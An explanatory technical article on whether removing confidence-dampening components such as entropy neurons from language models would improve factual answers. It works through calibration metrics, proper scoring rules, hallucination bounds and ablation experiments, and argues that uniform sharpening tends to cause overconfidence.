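# Should the components that dampen a language model's confidence be removed to get more confident factual answers?

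## What is being removed, and what "confident" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training on large amounts of text shapes these probabilities, and a chat assistant uses them to pick each token of its answer in turn. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have found parts of these networks that lower the probability of the token that the rest of the network makes most likely. A confidence-dampening component is any neuron, attention head or layer step with this effect.

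Some researchers have blocked components that dampen a language model's confidence to make correct facts more probable. When a model completes "The capital of Australia is", for example, the probability of "Canberra" can rise partway through the network and then drop in the last layer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this pattern in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, over 15 country-capital pairs, including Australia and Canberra. By blocking two operations in the last layer, they raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. A developer who wants firmer factual answers could make the same kind of change to a model before releasing it. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the component was doing and which of several quantities the developer means by confidence.

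### How a model produces a next token

Most language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and each layer in turn reads this vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own.

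A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head gives every earlier position in the text a weight and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. This lets the word "Australia" influence what the network computes at the word "is". The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that activation to the stream.

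After the last layer, a final normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that its overall size no longer varies. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector into one raw score per token in the vocabulary, the logit; GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. The softmax turns logits z into probabilities p:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes the probabilities more even. If only three tokens compete, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 63%, 23% and 14%, which lowers the confidence but keeps the order the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some final-layer neurons have roughly this effect. They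 enlarge the vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, and the normalization then scales everything else down.

The last step is decoding, the choice of one token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that systems typically either sample from the distribution or take the most probable token. The system divides all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, so the halving above is equivalent to a temperature of 2. Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token. At that setting, an edit that only scales the final logits back up changes no answers. With sampling, the same edit would raise the favoured token's probability in the example from 63% to 84%, whether or not that token was true. An edit that raises some tokens' logits relative to others can change the answer with either method.

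Claims about what a network favours "inside" rest on the logit lens. This technique takes the residual stream after an earlier layer and applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) uses it to measure accuracy and confidence layer by layer. The result is an extrapolation and can mislead. When Lv and colleagues applied the lens to the output of a single MLP, they saw neither the country nor the capital, though other measurements showed that this MLP was steering the stream from the country towards the capital.

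### Token probability, the whole answer, and stated confidence

Dampening components act on token probability, the probability of one next token given the exact text so far, which is narrower than confidence in a fact. For example, "The capital of Australia is" can also continue with "not" or "a". Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small tends towards "safe" continuations such as "not", and towards "located" when they reworded the prompt to "Australia's capital is". A low probability for "Canberra" may therefore reflect uncertainty about how the sentence continues rather than about which city is the capital. When they began the prompt with one or two example sentences about other capitals, the drop in the last layer became fairly slight, so a better prompt achieves part of what the edit is meant to achieve.

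*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much a model's measured confidence depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the token probability of each answer (the geometric mean over its tokens) after different lead-ins. The mean was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was identical because the answers were the same, but the models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset by the first measure and overconfident in all 20 by the second. Kim and Kang remark that a token score need not be a probability of being right at all. Anyone who reports that an edit made a model "more confident" also has to say what text preceded the answer.

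A questioner usually cares about the chance that the whole answer is right. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many responses at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The gap between token probability and answer probability widens when a model reasons step by step before answering, because the probability of its first token then does not measure the probability of the final answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes this limitation in its own measurements.

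Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the generated text, such as "I am 80% sure" or "probably Canberra". The network does not have to derive it from the token probabilities of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the activations just after a model's answer, before the model stated its confidence. At the best layer, these activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what any summary of the answer's token probabilities could explain. An edit that raises token probabilities might therefore leave stated confidence unchanged or shift it in an unintended way.

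An edit can raise any of these kinds of confidence without improving accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users and the automated systems that act on a model's output see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" looks the same whether the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 30% or 99%.

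### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. It discriminates when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. The invented example below shows how confidence can have one of these properties without the other. A model gives ten answers, six of them right. The first column shows the model's own confidences. The second shows those of a forecaster who always reports the overall success rate, called the base rate. The third shows the model's confidences after an edit that raises all of them.

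| Answer | Outcome | Model | Base rate only | Model, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
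| 10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The model is right 80% of the time in its 0.80 bin and 40% of the time in its 0.40 bin, so both gaps are zero. After the boost, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.35, which average to 0.25. If the model had been underconfident to begin with, the same boost would have reduced the error.

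The base-rate forecaster also has an ECE of zero. All its answers fall into one bin, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to tell a good answer from a bad one. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls such a policy "perfectly calibrated, but completely uninformative". It also describes the reverse case, in which an estimator assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one on a task with 50% accuracy. This estimator separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25.

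The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a coin flip. The boost does not change the model's AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. An edit that raises confidences without changing their order therefore cannot improve a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

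The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration and refinement, and that refinement improves as confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the model's score of 0.20 comes entirely from refinement. The boosted version has the same 0.20 plus 0.07 for miscalibration, so it scores worse than the forecaster who knows nothing about individual answers. Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare, though. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest where it rains almost every day, so always forecasting a 95% chance of rain gets an excellent score without any skill.

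Each of these measures can be applied to any kind of confidence, and the results can differ between kinds. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Calibration figures are often missing for widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

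### Ways of making the edit

Ablation switches off a component while the model runs. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation sets its output to its average over many texts, which removes its response to the particular prompt but keeps its average contribution. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablate a neuron with activation n, average activation n̄ and output vector w by adding (n̄ − n)w to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a network into states it never enters in ordinary use, so that some of the damage comes from the method. They also describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one, making it look less important than it is. This matters less in the last layer, where little or nothing comes afterwards.

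Masking attention stops a head from attending to chosen positions. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, most heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them promote common tokens such as "and" and "a", which lowers the probability of the answer. Lv and colleagues masked that position. They also used regression to fit a fixed vector that pulls the residual stream towards an average of frequent tokens, and subtracted it from the output of the last MLP.

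Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream and can serve either purpose. Joshi and colleagues found a direction along which small shifts lowered ECE without harming accuracy. Changing the weights makes an edit permanent. For instance, setting a neuron's output weights to zero is the same as zero-ablating it on every prompt, and Lv and colleagues' subtraction could be built into the layer's constant terms. A permanent edit applies to the questions the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

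### Hidden knowledge or honest probabilities

On one view, the component suppresses an answer the model has already worked out. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a given letter occurs in a word. The models scored close to chance, which was one in three, but simple classifiers could read the correct count from activations in the early and middle layers. The researchers traced the loss mainly to MLPs in the last two layers, which pushed the correct count down in favour of a wrong one. If factual recall works the same way, blocking the component would let the correct answer through. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) partly supports this view. On some questions, the true answer is the leading candidate partway through the network but not at the end. On others, several candidates compete throughout, and Ranade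 concludes that middle layers are neither uniformly more truthful than the last layer nor uniformly less.

The opposing view is that the component keeps the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Pretraining penalizes confident errors heavily, so a network can lower its loss by reducing its confidence in proportion to how often it is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues interpret the final-layer neurons they studied as a hedge against such errors. Joshi and colleagues found that in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on humanities questions levelled off around layer 26, while calibration error rose until about layer 28 and then fell, which they call a confidence correction phase. Lv and colleagues interpret the suppression they removed as protection against overconfidence, though they describe their account of the last MLP's role as anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2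 family.

Evidence for either view has to include the model's mistakes. A test that measures only the probability of the correct capital will count any dampening as a loss, because it leaves out the cases where the model favoured a false answer. Stolfo and colleagues examined both kinds of case and report that neurons which lower confidence make predictions worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. But any component that lowers the favoured token's probability would do the same, even one that lowers it far too much. Deciding between the two views requires testing whether, over all questions, the model's confidence is closer to its actual rate of success with the component in place or without it.

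## Scoring-rule theory and what log loss rewards

Log loss can be used to compare a model with and without a dampening component over all questions, because it gets worse when confidence is too high or too low. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.105 if that probability was 90% and 4.605 if it was 1%. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, minimizes average log loss. This is a reason to expect a pretrained model to have fairly well-calibrated probabilities before anyone edits it.

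### Why the true probability gives the lowest expected loss

Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative with respect to q is

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at q = p. Reporting any other q increases the expected loss by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

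A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than their true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper for any finite number of outcomes, which covers a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. (They treat scores as rewards to maximize, while machine learning treats them as losses to minimize.) According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

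Accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who gives the favoured answer 51% and one who gives it 99% get the same accuracy, so misstating confidence doesn't improve the score, but the score can't reveal it either.

The average probability given to the correct answer is a worse measure, though experiments on factual recall often report it. Gneiting and Raftery call it the linear score and show that it is improper, because forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating the probability of whatever they consider most likely. If a forecaster believes that one of two outcomes has probability p and reports q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in q with slope 2p − 1, so whenever p is above one half, the best report is 100%. Judging an edit by this average therefore favours overconfidence, even when the test includes questions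 that the model gets wrong. The rise that Lv and colleagues measured in the probability of correct capitals is a change in a linear score.

### Seventy right answers out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 every time and is right on 70 questions, so it is calibrated. An edit then raises the 0.70 to 0.95 without changing its preferred answers.

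| | Confidence 0.70 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the 70 right answers | 0.357 | 0.051 |
| Log loss on the 30 wrong answers | 1.204 | 2.996 |
| Mean log loss | 0.611 | 0.935 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Mean probability of the correct answer | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |

Someone who tested only the 70 right answers would see the loss fall by a factor of seven and report a success. But over all 100 questions, the mean loss rises by about half, to more than 0.693, which is the loss of a model that always gives both answers 50%. The mean probability of the correct answer still improves, because it is an improper score that rises with confidence whenever the favoured answer is right more than half the time.

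The result depends on the model having been calibrated before the edit. If it had answered 90 of the 100 questions correctly at a confidence of 0.70, the same edit would have lowered the mean loss from 0.441 to 0.346. The edit breaks even at about 85 correct answers, so anyone proposing to remove a dampening component has to show that the model was underconfident by enough to justify the size of the boost.

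### Splitting the loss into calibration and information

A single average does not reveal why a loss changed. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the expected loss under any strictly proper score splits into three terms:

expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Weather forecasters had long known this split for the Brier score, partly through the work of Allan Murphy. The derivation groups forecasts by reported confidence. Within each group, the expected loss is the loss from reporting the group's actual success rate, plus a penalty for the distance between that rate and the reported confidence. The average penalty across groups is the miscalibration term. The average of the remaining loss equals the loss from always reporting the overall base rate (uncertainty), minus a term for how far the groups' success rates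 lie from the base rate (resolution). For log loss, both distances are Kullback-Leibler divergences.

Applied to the ten invented answers of the previous section, with log loss in place of the Brier score, the split gives these values:

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.673 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.587 |
| Base rate only | 0.673 | 0 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Model, boosted | 0.673 | 0.086 | 0.207 | 0.794 |

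The boost leaves both resolution and AUROC unchanged because it only changes the confidence assigned to each of the two groups. Bröcker proves more generally that a forecast computed only from another forecast can't have higher resolution than the original.

Removing a component may change which answer the model prefers or how it ranks the answers, as well as its confidence, so resolution can rise or fall. Bröcker notes that a score can rank a less reliable forecast above a more reliable one if its resolution is sufficiently better. Measuring resolution and miscalibration separately therefore helps distinguish two explanations of what the component does. Removing it should raise resolution if it suppresses correct answers that the network has already worked out, and should raise miscalibration if it keeps confidence in line with accuracy. Both can happen at once, in which case the change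 in total loss shows which effect is larger. Remapping the confidences afterwards can repair miscalibration but cannot restore lost resolution.

### Why uniform sharpening cannot lower the training loss

Propriety means that honest probabilities would get the best expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them. A simple argument covers the crudest kind of error, in which all of a model's predictions are overconfident or underconfident by the same factor.

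Multiply every logit by a number b, so that b above 1 sharpens the distribution and b below 1 flattens it. If y is the token that actually came next, the loss at one position is

ℓ(b) = −b z_y + ln Σ_j exp(b z_j)

Differentiating with respect to b gives

ℓ′(b) = Σ_j p_b(j) z_j − z_y

where p_b(j) is the probability of token j after the scaling. The sum is the model's own expected logit: the average logit of the next token if the model's probabilities were true. The other term is the logit of the token that did come next. If training has reached an optimum at b = 1, the average derivative over the training text is zero there, and so

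average logit of the actual token = average of the model's expected logit

The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in b, so it is lowest wherever its slope is zero. No amount of uniform sharpening or flattening can lower the training loss.

In the example of the 100 questions, suppose the preferred answer has a logit of 0.847 and the other has a logit of 0, giving probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The model's expected logit is 0.70 × 0.847 = 0.593. The average logit of the actual answers is the same, because the preferred answer is right 70% of the time. After sharpening raises the preferred answer's probability to 0.95, its logit is 2.944. The model's expected logit is then 2.797, but the average logit of the actual answers is only 2.061. The slope is therefore positive, so reducing b would reduce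 the loss.

Training can make this adjustment easily. In GPT-2, the final normalization also multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a trained number and adds another. Multiplying all these trained numbers by b multiplies every logit by b. If the model were overconfident or underconfident on average, training would consistently push these few weights in one direction over billions of tokens.

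Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a similar argument for whole texts. They take every text whose probability under the model is above some threshold, multiply that probability by a factor s, and then renormalize. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has the same size as the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the gap is not zero, some other s gives a lower loss. As they point out, this checks calibration at only one threshold, which is a weaker requirement than a low ECE.

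### When minimizing a proper loss yields calibration

A model could pass the test of uniform scaling and still be overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains what prevents this. It first shows that a proper loss is not enough by itself, using the example of logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Half of the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the correct probability there is 50%. The best-fitting curve rises through this region, so it is overconfident on both sides of zero. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss, so training moves away from it.

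Logistic regression cannot correct its own output. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in 70% of the cases where it reports 0.7, and because the loss is proper, no replacement for 0.7 does better. If it is miscalibrated, replacing each reported value with the actual frequency lowers the loss. A predictor can therefore be calibrated without being close to the best possible one.

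Real networks do this only approximately, so the quantitative version matters more. For log loss with two outcomes, let G be the largest reduction in loss that anyone could get by adding a correction to the logit, where the correction varies gradually with the logit and never exceeds 4 in size. Let E be the smooth calibration error on the logit scale, a relative of ECE that avoids sorting answers into bins. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

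2E² ≤ G ≤ 4E

A small remaining gain therefore guarantees a small calibration error, but the guarantee is loose because it bounds the square of E. If a correction could still reduce log loss by 0.01, E can be as high as 0.07, so a model can be very close to the best achievable loss and still be visibly miscalibrated.

Whether large networks meet the condition is partly conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers can carry out any such correction, so a deep network that could gain from one would probably have learned it by the end of training. They call the version of this argument that relies on the training algorithm "informal and speculative". The condition also concerns the loss on new data, which can stay high while the training loss falls. This happened with older image classifiers, which memorized small training sets and became badly overconfident. Language models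 are trained on so much text that the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often watch only the error rate and keep training.

### From the whole model to one component

A network could make the correction these theorems describe through a late layer that lowers confidence wherever it exceeds accuracy. But the theorems apply wherever in the network the correction happens, even if it is spread across all the layers.

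The rescaling argument extends to a single component, but it is much weaker there. If a neuron's output is multiplied by a, then a = 1 is the trained model and a = 0 is zero ablation. Training could have changed a by adjusting the neuron's output weights, so at a minimum of the loss a slight change in a cannot help. But ablation is a large change, and the loss need not be convex in a as it is in b, so ablation could still lower the loss. The argument also applies to any trained neuron, whatever its function, so it doesn't show whether a component reduces loss by improving calibration or by making better guesses. A component could even worsen calibration on its own while a later one compensates. Removing a component also need not amount to a single change in b. For example, the final-layer neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied scale the logits by an amount that varies with the text.

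The guarantees also hold only on average over the training text, and questions about capitals make up a tiny share of it. A model could be underconfident on them and overconfident on other questions at the same confidence level, and adjusting that level might then not reduce the overall loss. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that the model is near its optimum on each test set when they apply the theory to separate sets. They consider this plausible if each set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text.

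Log loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the text is true. If writers repeat a misconception, a well-trained model gives it a high probability. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, from the scope of their theory. Anyone who argues for keeping a dampening component therefore has to show that a model calibrated on text is also calibrated on the correctness of its answers.

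### From next tokens to whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues examined when calibration carries over to whole answers. They consider a model that gives 70% probability to one meaning, counting all its wordings together, on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of that answer, which is what a confidence-dampening component would do if it worked at the level of meanings. They prove that a model's confidence in whole answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based only on that confidence, would lower the loss on the complete text.

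A language model can make the adjustment only one token at a time. Before it has written anything, it has to shift the probability of the first token according to how likely that token is to lead to a Paris-type answer. Calibration on whole answers should therefore emerge when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. The researchers prove some steps of this argument only in weaker forms and call the mechanism as a whole conjectured.

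They tested it in more than 650 evaluations, using Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of trivia-style factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each model produced 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models below a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, so a weak model can be well calibrated even when most of its answers are wrong.

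Base models lost calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The condition fails there because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working it out. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can also break calibration because much of it does not minimize log loss.

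To test the condition more directly, the researchers trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the GSM8K problems. Each module had to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the module predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. This is a correlation within one family of models and one dataset, but the theory predicted it in advance and the test required no correct answers.

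These results count against sharpening a base model that answers factual questions directly. Its confidence in whole answers already matches its accuracy with all its components in place, so a general boost would make it overconfident. The exception is step-by-step reasoning, where higher confidence would be better calibrated if the most common answer is almost always right but the model gives it much less than full probability. Lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote over several samples would favor that answer more strongly without removing any components. The evaluations did not include edited models, so the effect of removing a particular component remains to be measured.

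### Calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A model with calibrated probabilities can still be wrong every time it answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on the rate of such errors, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. The bound applies to facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays. For these facts, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

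In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain, and only the disagreement between them revealed the model's uncertainty. Sharpening the distribution would make a model in this position repeat one wrong date more consistently, which would remove that sign of uncertainty without correcting the error.

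Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its outputs do not follow the distribution of the training text, so it is not calibrated in the sense that pretraining rewards.

### Grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The incentives change after pretraining, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing scores higher on average however small p is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer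 with errors in it. A developer who selects models by such scores will prefer one that always guesses to an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

Penalizing errors restores the incentive to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be c = t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, so that one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

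These penalties show when overconfidence does harm. Suppose a model, or a system built on it, gets the same 100 questions and answers whenever its confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty per error | Score at confidence 0.70 | Score at confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −200 |
| 99% | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The boost changes nothing at thresholds below 70%, where both versions answer, or above 95%, where both abstain. Between 70% and 95%, the sharpened model answers questions when it should abstain. An accuracy benchmark corresponds to the top row, so it can't show this difference.

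Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from decisions made at different probability thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the same factor as in the derivative at the start of this section, which is 4 at 50%, about 21 at 95% and about 101 at 99%. Pretraining therefore puts most pressure on a model's calibration near certainty, where slight overconfidence leads to mistakes in the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

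Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published an updated version of the argument about grading in *Nature*, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of the incentive in training. Models were rewarded for saying "I don't know" through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Moderate rewards cut the number of wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, and the size of the reward controlled the trade-off. This matches the arithmetic. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining r, answering has the higher expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is above r.

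*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) measures abstention as a decision by reporting coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. At a 90% confidence threshold, the calibrated model in the example answers no questions. The sharpened model answers all of them and gets 30% wrong, three times the error rate the threshold was meant to allow.

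## Experiments that switch off single neurons and heads

Training on log loss should keep a model's probabilities roughly calibrated on average, but researchers can't tell from the theory which parts of the network do this. In ablation experiments, they look for these parts by switching off one neuron or attention head, running the model on ordinary text and measuring how its predictions change.

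This line of work began in 2023, when Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but hardly any visible effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues found them again and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than doing the same to other neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, so high entropy means low confidence. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out how these neurons act and what happens without them.

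### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

Multiplying a final-layer neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix usually shows what the neuron does, because the result is the amount it adds to each token's logit. An entropy neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the probabilities, so its large output weights are surprising. Developers train language models with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that don't help to lower the loss, so weights that stay large probably do something useful.

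Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small. A singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space of the residual stream into perpendicular directions and shows how strongly the matrix passes each one on. The strength drops to almost zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions barely affect any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.

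The output of these neurons still lengthens the residual stream. The final normalization divides the stream by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the stream's length after the mean is subtracted. Suppose the stream has length L and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 1.73L. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(L² + 3L²) = 2L, so the normalization divides by twice as much. The unembedding maps the added vector to almost nothing, so every logit falls to about half its previous value.

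The table shows what this does to three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Probability, logits 4, 2, 0 | Loss if it comes next | Probability, logits 2, 1, 0 | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.143 | 0.67 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.12 | 2.143 | 0.24 | 1.408 |
| C | 0.02 | 4.143 | 0.09 | 2.408 |

Halving the logits leaves the ranking of A, B and C unchanged. It raises the loss by 0.265 when A comes next, and lowers it by 0.735 when B does and by 1.735 when C does. If B always came next when A did not, halving would lower the average loss whenever A came next less than 73.5% of the time. A neuron with this effect is useful if it activates where the model's 87% probability for A is too high, and harmful where that probability is accurate.

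### Separating the effect of the normalization

Ablating a neuron can change the logits through the unembedding or through the divisor in the normalization. To separate these effects, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice. The first time, they let everything after the neuron respond, which gave the total effect. The second time, they held the divisor at its original value, which gave the direct effect. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones in GPT-2 small, using 25,600 tokens of web text.

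For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Meta's LLaMA2 7B. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, it accounted for only 30–40%, so entropy neurons in those models are weaker and also act on individual logits.

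The researchers suspect that dropout contributes to this difference. Dropout randomly zeroes some activations during training, which encourages a network to store information redundantly. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had more strongly suppressed directions in its unembedding. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds that such directions matter more for a model's predictions than would be expected from their small direct effect.

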